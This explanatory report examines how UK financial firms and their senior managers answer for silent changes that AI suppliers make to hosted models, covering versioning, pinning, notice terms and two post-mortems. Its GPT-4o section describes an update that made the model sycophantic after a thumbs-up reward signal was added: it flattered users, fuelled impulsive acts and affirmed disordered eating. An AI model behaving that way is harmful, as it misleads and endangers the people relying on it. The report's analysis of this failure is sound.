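# Reasonable steps when an AI supplier changes its model without notice

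## How a supplier's AI model changes and who answers for it

Banks, insurers and lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) models to sort complaints, assess loan applications, process claims and answer customers. Often another company, the supplier, owns the model, runs it on its own servers and sells access over the internet. The supplier can change the model at any time and does not always tell the firms that use it. A firm that uses the model in its business (a deployer) may test and approve one version in March, and by May it may be using a different version, under the same product name, to write to its customers. If the new behaviour harms someone or breaks a rule, regulators and courts have to decide what the deployer and its managers should have done about a change they did not make and may not have known about.

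Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), named individuals answer for areas of a financial firm's business. When a breach occurs in a manager's area, the question is whether the manager took "reasonable steps", meaning the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. Sheldon Mills (2026), in *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, asked what such steps look like when "the model you rely on updates weekly". Mills was then leading a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. He added that the model may contain components the firm does not directly control, and that it may behave differently as soon as new data arrives. He argued that existing frameworks assume that systems update occasionally, models behave predictably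 and responsibility sits clearly within the firm, and that AI puts all of these assumptions in doubt.

Mills left the question open in January 2026, and his review did not lead to a new rule. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the July 2026 report left unchanged both the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms work towards good outcomes for retail customers. A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that the review told firms to pay particular attention to their dependence on third parties, including AI model providers. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The legal standard is still general, and each firm has to work out what it means for a model that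 somebody else controls.

### The supply chain

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, trains the model. A host runs the model on its computers and sells access to it. The host may be the developer itself or a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Access is normally through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send a request to another and receive a result. A software vendor uses the API to build a product, such as a tool that reads complaints and drafts replies, and the deployer buys that product and uses it to deal with its own customers. The developer and the host both count as suppliers because either can change the model. Some companies, including Google, fill several of these roles.

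A lender that buys a complaints tool has a contract with the vendor but may have none with the model's developer. If the developer changes the model, the news has to pass through the host and the vendor to reach the lender, and the contracts between them may not require anyone to pass it on. Mills also included data providers in the chain. A credit-scoring product depends on borrower files from outside the firm, and a change in those files can change its results even if the software stays the same.

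### Where the changes happen

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes after release, sorts those changes into model, system and surface layers.

The model layer is the model itself, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine the output for a given input. A supplier can change the weights by training the model further. It can also replace the model with a smaller one that has learned to imitate it, a technique called distillation. A third option is to quantize the weights, which means storing each number less precisely so that the model runs faster on cheaper hardware. Each rounding error is tiny, but there are billions of them, and together they can change the result in a borderline case, such as whether a complaint goes to a specialist.

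The system layer is everything the supplier or vendor puts around the weights. It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. Adding a line that asks for shorter answers may cause the model to drop warnings about missed payments. Safety classifiers are programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a stricter setting might block messages from customers who describe distress or fraud. Many products also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents for the model to draw on before it answers, so a new index or an outdated policy document changes the answer. The model may have tools, such as a function that looks up an account balance, and the supplier can add, remove or alter them. Routing determines which of several models handles a request, often so that easy requests go to a cheap one. Abraham and Bucknall also include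 the amount of computation used for an answer and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model processes.

The surface layer concerns how people reach the model. A company's public chatbot and its API can behave differently even under the same model name, and a supplier can switch models mid-session. An employee who tests a few difficult cases in the public chatbot therefore learns little about the product the firm bought through the API.

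Rules on AI apply mostly to the model layer, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, but many of the changes happen in the system layer. A deployer that asks its supplier only whether the model has changed can therefore receive a truthful "no" on the day the supplier replaces the safety classifier. The deployer may also maintain part of the system layer itself. In a complaints tool, for example, the vendor often writes the system prompt, but the deployer may maintain the documents that the tool retrieves, so a firm that blames its supplier for a shift in behaviour may have caused it with its own edit.

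### Silent updates and model names

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects the behaviour of a deployed AI system and that the supplier does not disclose with a named version and a date. A retrained model with a new version number and a dated release note is therefore not a silent update, however much it disrupts the firms that use it. An unannounced change to a classifier or to routing is a silent update if it materially affects what users see, even if the model's weights stay the same. A material change would also be a silent update if the supplier's notice mentioned only vague "improvements" and did not name a version.

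The definition still has two problems. The first is the word "materially". Abraham and Bucknall complain that governance frameworks often rely on "material" or "substantial" change without making clear when a supplier must disclose or re-evaluate, and a change that is trivial for a travel agent may matter a lot to a lender. The second is that their test depends on public disclosure, because they study what outsiders can verify. A supplier might tell its business customers privately and publish nothing. A deployer's legal position probably depends more on what it knew or could have found out than on what the public knew.

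Whether a deployer notices a change depends partly on the model name its software uses. A snapshot is an identifier for one fixed version, while an alias is a name that stays the same when the version behind it changes. From May 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a model under the name deepseek-chat, and Abraham and Bucknall found that the model behind that name then moved through several versions. A program that called deepseek-chat in its first month would have kept working without edits while its answers came from a different model. DeepSeek's changelog records one of these changes, the upgrade to version 2.5, so that change was not strictly silent. A deployer that never read the changelog would have been as unaware of the upgrade as if it had not been announced, but would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known.

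Pinning means calling a snapshot instead of an alias, so that the named version changes only when the deployer chooses or the supplier retires it. It is the most obvious precaution against unannounced changes, but a snapshot identifies only the version of the model, and classifiers, routing and other parts of the system may change around it. A developer can also make a model's answers more repeatable by setting the "temperature" to zero, which reduces the randomness in its choice of words, or by fixing the seed from which that randomness starts. Abraham and Bucknall note that these controls reduce variation within one snapshot but do not guarantee that the same snapshot will still be running next month.

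### Who answers to whom

When a supplier's change causes harm, four relationships come into play, and each has its own rules and its own consequences.

The firm answers to its supervisor, which in the UK means the FCA and, for the soundness of banks and insurers, the Prudential Regulation Authority. Wraight (2026) explains in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that regulated firms remain responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency planning when they buy from third parties. The law firm CMS, writing on the early signals from the Mills Review, took the regulator's position to be that complexity is not a valid defence for a failure. Supervisors also have a newer power to oversee certain critical suppliers directly, which adds to the firm's own duties without replacing them. So far the Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services,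 Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

A named manager answers to the same supervisor, but personally. A breach by the firm does not by itself prove that the manager failed, because the test is what he or she did about it. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, says the FCA expects senior managers to maintain oversight of AI deployment even though many AI models are hard to explain, and that this may have slowed adoption. Silent updates make oversight harder, since a manager may understand a system well when approving it and much less well a month later. CMS suggested that statements of responsibilities, which set out what each senior manager answers for, might come to cover technical governance.

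The firm also answers to the people it harms. A customer who acted on wrong information, or whose claim the firm wrongly refused, may sue for breach of contract or negligence. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the firm took the care a reasonable firm would have taken (the "standard of care") and, if not, whether that failure caused the loss. The usual remedy is compensation, which the customer can seek even if no supervisor investigates.

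The supplier answers to the firm mainly through their contract. The contract may require the supplier to give notice of changes or to keep an old version available for a period. It may also cap the supplier's liability at a small sum and let the supplier change the service at will. Even a generous contract only moves money between the two companies, and the firm still has the same duties to its supervisor.

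The same event can have different results in each of these relationships. Suppose a lender uses a vendor's tool to draft its final replies to complaints, and each reply must tell the customer about the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The supplier of the underlying model starts routing routine requests to a cheaper model without telling anyone, and for three weeks the letters go out without that information. The lender has probably broken a conduct rule, whatever the cause. The complaints manager may still have taken reasonable steps if staff sampled the letters regularly and acted once they saw the fault. A customer who dropped a good claim because the letter didn't mention any further recourse might seek compensation. The lender has a contract only with the vendor, and may recover nothing if the vendor's terms permit changes to the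 underlying model.

### How far UK finance depends on suppliers

The best evidence on scale is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in a series the Bank runs with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the sample was 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The table combines figures from DIGIT and Wraight.

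| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all reported AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all reported AI systems | – | 16% | 7% |

High-materiality systems are those that firms rate as mattering most. They form a small and shrinking share of the total, so third-party high-materiality systems make up only about 4% of all the systems firms reported. But both the number of high-materiality systems and the third-party share of them rose between 2024 and 2026, so firms reported more third-party systems in important roles than they had two years earlier. According to DIGIT, the regulators warned that differences in respondents and survey scope limit direct comparison between years.

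The 53% is also an imperfect measure of exposure to silent updates. It may include third-party software that runs on the firm's own machines and changes only when the firm installs a new version. It may also leave out systems that firms counted as internal because their own staff built them, even though they run on a supplier's hosted model. The type of AI in use suggests greater exposure. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models that suppliers typically host, made up 17% of AI use cases that year. In 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories do not match exactly, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

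Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents to the 2026 survey said they understood their in-house AI systems deeply, but only 24% said the same of systems they got from third parties. As many as 81% depended on their contracts and on assurances from vendors. An audit report or completed questionnaire describes a system on a certain date, so it may no longer be accurate after a silent update. Many respondents evidently saw this weakness. When asked about governance difficulties, 54% picked applying model risk management principles (the inventory, testing, approval and monitoring that supervisors expect for models) to vendors' models, and 49% picked overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence.

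The consequences of a changed model also depend on what a firm lets it do. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as produce text. Most used them to support human decisions, but 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 16% used agents for automated communications with customers. Only 2%, or about two firms, gave agents broad autonomy. Of these respondents, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

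## GPT-4o in April 2025 and Claude Code in spring 2026: two updates that went wrong

A firm that reviews its AI systems once a quarter could have missed both incidents entirely. OpenAI began changing the model behind its ChatGPT chatbot on 24 April 2025 and started undoing the change four days later. Anthropic's problems with Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, lasted from 4 March to 20 April 2026. Both companies later published a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and why, so readers can compare what was happening on a given day with what a customer could have known.

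### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users can also favour answers that agree with them.

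Some invented numbers show how this can make a model flatter users. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An answer that points out the flaw scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while an answer that praises the plan scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total and the thumbs signal the rest, the critical answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.63. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

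OpenAI's early assessment was that the update had weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thought the combination might have caused the sycophancy.

The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A DeepLearning.AI article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. In a lender's business, the model might similarly encourage a borrower who plans to stop paying the mortgage to force the bank to negotiate, instead of warning them about repossession.

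Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, possibly because it agreed with them more. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the in-house experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. No test in the release process measured it either, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

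### What a customer could have known in April 2025

| Date (2025) | What happened | What a deployer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the update | Very little: OpenAI did not announce it, and its release notes were thin |
| 26–27 April | OpenAI monitors early use and user feedback | Odd answers in its own records, and other users' complaints |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI edits the system prompt to limit the damage | That answers had shifted again under the same model name |
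| 28 April | OpenAI starts a rollback that takes about 24 hours | That some users might have the old version and others the new one |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short first statement | That the update was faulty, and roughly why |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full post-mortem | The causes and the gaps in testing |

The update probably counts as a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, since the model was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the change because it expected it to be "fairly subtle". By Wednesday 30 April, the story was big enough that several journalists had contacted the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) about it. A deployer could fairly say that it knew nothing on Friday 25 April, but by that Wednesday this would have been a poor excuse for a firm whose staff relied on ChatGPT.

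In six days, ChatGPT users went from the old model to the new one, then to the new one with an altered system prompt, and then back to the old one. A firm investigating a bad answer from that weekend would need to know the hour ChatGPT produced it, because all three versions had the same model name.

It is less clear whether the update reached business customers who used the API. OpenAI's post-mortem and its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, both discuss GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and neither mentions the API. Willison described the model as a custom GPT-4o used by ChatGPT, which suggests that the API's fixed snapshots did not change. A firm that had pinned a snapshot was therefore probably unaffected. OpenAI's accounts do not show whether the update reached firms that called an alias. Pinning would not have protected an employee who used ChatGPT to draft a letter, because the chatbot ran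 whichever version OpenAI chose.

An ordinary regression test (a fixed set of cases rerun after a change) might well have missed the fault. If a lender had tested only questions about loan interest rates or complaint deadlines, the model could have answered them all correctly and still flattered every customer who was wrong. OpenAI's own, much larger tests had the same weakness. A few test cases in which customers are mistaken and want to be told they are right would have been more likely to catch the fault, but few firms had an obvious reason to write them before April 2025.

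In its post-mortem, OpenAI said it would announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations. Elsewhere in the same post, it promised only to "try to communicate" even subtle changes that can meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT. Neither promise covers the API or specifies how far in advance OpenAI will give notice. OpenAI also said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when trials with users looked good, add tests for sycophancy and consider letting volunteers try some updates early.

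A deployer may learn little even when a supplier announces a change. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the company was rolling out changes to make its GPT-5.6 Sol model "more efficient across the board", with the exact impact still to be quantified (Willison, 2026). Customers learned that their usage allowance would go further, but not whether the model's answers would change.

### Three changes to Claude Code

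Press accounts of the Claude Code incident describe a cut in reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 and a faulty memory change on 26 March. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) confirms both dates and adds a third change, on 16 April. Together, the three changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and Claude Cowork. Anthropic does not say which change affected which product, but it does say that the API was unaffected.

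Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. In February Anthropic had set the default to "high", and some users then waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default on 4 March. A message inside the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

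The change of 26 March was meant to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for previous edits are available at each step. It also keeps recently processed text in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper. Because text leaves the cache after an hour without activity, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle that long. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. The model continued its task, increasingly without a record of why it had started. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made some customers use up their allowances faster than expected, because each shortened request no longer matched the text in the cache.

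The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, and one did so even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. At the same time, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The company removed the word limits on 20 April.

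| Date (2026) | What happened | What a deployer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort falls from high to medium | The change and the reason for it, from the message in the product |
| Early March | Anthropic starts to investigate complaints | Its own staff's complaints, and those that other users published |
| 26 March | The faulty deletion of reasoning begins | Only the symptoms; Anthropic mentions no notice to users |
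| 7 April | Anthropic restores the higher effort setting | That one cause of poor results had gone |
| 10 April | Version 2.1.101 fixes the bug | That sessions had become more consistent |
| 16 April | The length limits arrive with Opus 4.7 | That there was a new model, and perhaps shorter answers |
| 20 April | Version 2.1.116 removes the limits | That quality had changed again |
| 23 April | Anthropic publishes its post-mortem | All three causes, with dates |

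These seven weeks were confusing for customers. A firm that reported forgetful behaviour on 8 April, and then heard that Anthropic had restored the effort setting on 7 April, could easily have thought the problem was fixed while the bug was still there. A firm that retested on 16 April because of the new model would probably have blamed the model for any problems the length limits caused. Anthropic had trouble too, because each change affected different users on a different schedule, and the company says the early reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback.

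### Why pinning the model would not have helped

When the post-mortem appeared, Willison (2026) pointed out that the faults were in the system layer around the models, which he called the harness, and not in the models themselves. A customer could have used the same snapshot of Opus 4.6 from the start of March to the end of April and still had all three problems.

A firm that called the API directly was unaffected because it chose its own effort setting, wrote its own system prompt and decided how much of the conversation to send back. But an insurer that had never used Claude Code could still have been affected if a vendor had built the insurer's claims tool on the Agent SDK.

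Pinning the Claude Code version might have worked better than pinning the model. Anthropic gave version numbers for two of the fixes, which suggests that at least some of the faults came with particular releases. A firm that tested each release before installing it widely might have avoided some of the faults, though it would also have waited longer for the fixes. Anthropic does not say whether older releases were free of the faults.

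A regression test might have caught the cut in effort if it included hard tasks. It would almost certainly have missed the deletion bug, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, because test suites normally start a fresh session for each case and run straight through. The length limits caused a 3% drop, or about three cases in a hundred, which a firm could easily put down to chance. InfoQ (2026) gives much the same reasons for Anthropic's failure to catch the problems: staff were using different builds, the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to pick up a 3% drop.

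Small tests are weak evidence for or against a change in a model. After complaints about another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) compared a new run of 21 programming tasks with one from 5 May. The model had solved 19 tasks before the complaints and solved 18 afterwards, while its average code quality score rose. A difference of one task could be luck. The comparison was possible only because someone had kept the earlier run.

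Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, had far more data. She published an analysis of 6,852 of the tool's session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found a shift from researching a problem first towards editing the code first, along with a measurable decline in the depth of reasoning. Anthropic's post-mortem does not confirm every claim she made, but the symptoms match closely. Her audit shows that a customer who has kept ordinary records of use can measure such a change without access to the model or help from the supplier. Few deployers will have nearly as many records, and a lender that keeps only the final text of each letter would have no tool calls to count.

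Anthropic's promises were mostly about its own testing. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and the company will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will trial changes that might make the model less capable and release them gradually. The company also pointed to a new social media account, with matching threads on the code-sharing site GitHub, where it would explain product decisions. It did not promise to tell customers about a change before making it. Gradual release should limit the harm from a bad update, but two offices of the same firm could get different behaviour on the same day.

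### Other incidents and what they can prove

Anthropic had already experienced a run of quality problems in late summer 2025, which it blamed on bugs. A notice that Willison quoted on 9 September listed a bug that had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added a third model, Opus 3. A firm that used Opus 3 and checked the first notice would have wrongly concluded that it had nothing to investigate.

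Users, rather than a post-mortem, documented a dispute in August 2026. ChatGPT subscribers who had selected a GPT-5.6 model found signs that a smaller one, GPT-5.5-mini, was answering them. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber reported that the server data for a request on 23 August named the smaller model, and that ChatGPT had shown no notice of a switch. That user's requests were going to the right model again by the afternoon of 26 August. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user complained that the screen still showed the model as 5.6 Sol. Someone who was apparently on OpenAI's staff replied there that access to some models "may be temporarily limited based on account activity" and declined to describe the checks. If the users were right, the name on the screen did not reliably show which model had answered.

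Problems of this sort may also affect API customers, not just chatbot users. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) and listed three parts of its API as affected. OpenAI gave no cause in its first entry, and "degraded performance" can mean slow responses as well as worse answers.

These two cases don't show how often suppliers' changes go wrong. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and only one led to a post-mortem like this, but smaller faults in the others may have gone unreported. Both companies also wrote their own accounts, and outsiders can check only parts of them.

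The incidents that become public are probably also unusual. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and Claude Code's users are programmers, who quickly notice faults and know how to document them. Anthropic said its users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. A bank customer who receives a pleasant but misleading letter has nothing to compare it with and may never complain, so the same fault in a bank's complaints tool could last much longer.

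The two post-mortems are good evidence that such changes are foreseeable, which matters in a negligence claim. Since 2 May 2025, deployers have been able to read OpenAI's admission that an unannounced update passed its tests and still behaved badly. Since 23 April 2026, they have also been able to read Anthropic's account of a product that got worse while its API stayed the same. Relying on a supplier's assurances alone, as many UK firms do, is therefore harder to defend, because both suppliers had tested their changes and believed they were safe to release.

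## What AI suppliers promise about versions and notice

OpenAI and Anthropic promise to warn business customers before they withdraw a model. They promise much less about changes to a model that stays in service, and changes of this kind went wrong in April 2025 and spring 2026.

The table compares the terms of five suppliers. OpenAI's terms come from its retirement policy as of 18 November 2026 and the May 2025 version of its services agreement. Anthropic's come mainly from its *Model IDs and versioning* (24 November 2026) and *Model deprecations* (3 December 2026). The Azure entry combines undated Microsoft documentation with a 2026 schedule listed in Change Radar's tracking page, *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. Most of the Google and Amazon entries come from Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study.

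| Supplier | Versions, aliases and automatic upgrades | Notice before retirement | Other changes and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Dated snapshots; the alias chat-latest moves to a new model every six to nine weeks | "At least 6 months" for general models, 3 months for specialised and image models, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Email if an update "materially reduces" functionality, and a right to leave; liability capped at a year's fees |
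| Anthropic's Claude API | Every model ID is a snapshot; some older models also have aliases | "At least 60 days" for publicly released models | Components around the model "can change over time"; either side may end the contract |
| Google Vertex AI | Versioned names; the auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model" | Sets its own dates for the Claude models it manages | Does not disclose quantization |
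| Azure OpenAI | Shows the version served; upgraded some GPT-4o deployments automatically from 9 March 2026 | At least 60 days, and no retirement within 365 days of launch | Adds its own content filter by default; does not disclose quantization |
| Amazon Bedrock | Shows the version served | Sets its own dates for Claude models | Does not disclose quantization |

### How much warning a retirement brings

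On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both on 14 January 2027, giving customers three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows a faster timetable when safety or compliance concerns require one, but its entry for these models gives no such reason. The models also don't look like the policy's examples of specialised models, which are variants for chat, coding and research. By the end of October a customer had started a thread on OpenAI's forum complaining of a shutdown "without required notice".

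That customer may have a contractual argument. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If the retirement policy counts as documentation, three months' notice might breach the warranty. The customer would find it difficult to recover much money, for reasons explained below.

Anthropic promises less notice and has kept closely to that promise. It gave 60 to 62 days' notice of every retirement it announced in 2026, whereas users of Claude Opus 3 had about six months in 2025. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date each current model might be retired. For Claude Opus 5.5 that is 22 September 2027, so a lender adopting it in December 2026 can plan on about nine months of use.

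Sixty days' notice is short for a regulated firm. Suppose a vendor receives Anthropic's email on day 1 and tells the lender on day 10. The lender spends 15 days testing the replacement model, the vendor spends another 15 rewriting the system prompt to deal with the failures, and the lender spends 10 more retesting. That takes them to day 50, and the committee that approves models may not meet before day 60. If the vendor waits a month to tell the lender, they can't finish this work by day 60. Anthropic emails only customers who are actively using the model through its own API, and tells those on cloud platforms to check the platform's dates instead of relying on an email.

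Chatbot users get the least warning. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later, with no change to the API. According to OpenAI's help pages, business customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April, but only inside custom versions of the chatbot.

The retirement date also depends on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock kept a model from the Canadian developer Cohere for eleven months after Cohere had dropped it. A firm that needs more time can sometimes get it by changing host, though the model may behave differently there. Azure, for example, screens content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not.

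Requests to a retired model fail with an error on both Claude and Azure, but Azure began automatically upgrading GPT-4o about three weeks before the model's retirement date of 31 March 2026. If a firm's complaints tool stops working, staff have to write the letters themselves until someone fixes it. It is worse if the tool carries on with a model nobody at the firm has tested, because there may be no reason for anyone to check it.

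### Notice of changes to a model still in service

OpenAI publishes many of its other changes, usually on the day they take effect. On 22 September 2026 it released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images, and advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same. An insurer using GPT-6 Luna to assess photographs of damaged cars would have had its standard of assessment change that day. The change was an improvement and OpenAI disclosed it, but the insurer would have had no chance to test it first.

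The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires OpenAI to email a customer if an update materially reduces the service's functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. OpenAI has since revised the agreement, effective 1 January 2026 according to the tracking service ConductAtlas (2026), so customers should check the clause in the version they accepted.

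This clause has several weaknesses as a protection against silent updates. OpenAI first judges whether functionality has fallen, and it would probably not have sent an email about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it thought was an improvement. Five business days is hardly enough to rerun a set of tests, let alone choose another supplier. The right does not cover beta features, which OpenAI may change at any time without notice. Leaving may also be expensive, because any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment falls due at once unless the customer terminates "for cause". The agreement does not make clear whether leaving because of an update counts as cause.

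OpenAI's agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. A lender that paid OpenAI £30,000 in that period and then spent £500,000 on correcting letters and compensating borrowers could usually recover £30,000 at most. It might recover nothing, because the agreement also excludes indirect and consequential losses, and OpenAI could argue that payments to borrowers are such losses. Another clause makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output is accurate and suitable for its purpose. If a borrower sued OpenAI over the lender's application, the lender would generally have to cover OpenAI's costs.

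Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy, but it can add a new safety classifier without changing either. Under the commercial terms that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, Anthropic can end the contract for convenience with 30 days' notice, compared with the 60 days it promises before retiring a model.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, model retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They also put four questions about hosting to seven hosts: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

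One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar evidence had led to similar scores, but did not score the companies independently. When every company scored zero on a question, the team searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

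The mean score was 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI had the most points (23), followed by Cohere (22), Anthropic (20) and Google (18), and Meta had the fewest (8). Cohere's percentage score was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two of the questions applied only to chatbots, and Cohere had none.

| What the supplier makes public | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
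| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changes that affect safety, marked as such in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| A way to match the model served to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most changelogs covered new models and prices much better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four of the nine developers (the paper gives both figures) documented behaviour changes version by version. None of the seven developers with a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running.

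The zero at the bottom of the table affects any deployer that relies on a supplier's safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for systems named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't identify which snapshot produced the results. A bank that put this report in its approval file would have good evidence about some version of GPT-5, but couldn't show that this was the version it was using. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest found across several internal versions, and customers can't check that the model answering their requests is the one Anthropic tested.

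Better evidence is technically possible. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from its files, so even a tiny change to a file produces a different code. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the numerical precision at which it runs each model. The host scores otherwise help little in choosing between suppliers, because six of the seven hosts scored three out of four and Fireworks AI scored two.

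A low score means only that an outsider could not find the information, which some customers may have received privately. Abraham and Bucknall stress that it is not evidence of misconduct. Meta's low score partly reflects an API that was open only to some users during parts of the study. The scores also do not measure how often suppliers make silent updates or how much harm these updates do. The total combines things that matter a great deal to a lender, such as being able to pin a version, with minor conveniences, such as a machine-readable changelog. A deployer would learn more from the answers to five or six of the questions than from the ranking.

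Some suppliers also restrict the testing that might fill these gaps. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that ban or may discourage independent benchmarking. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict customers from using their services to build competing products, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

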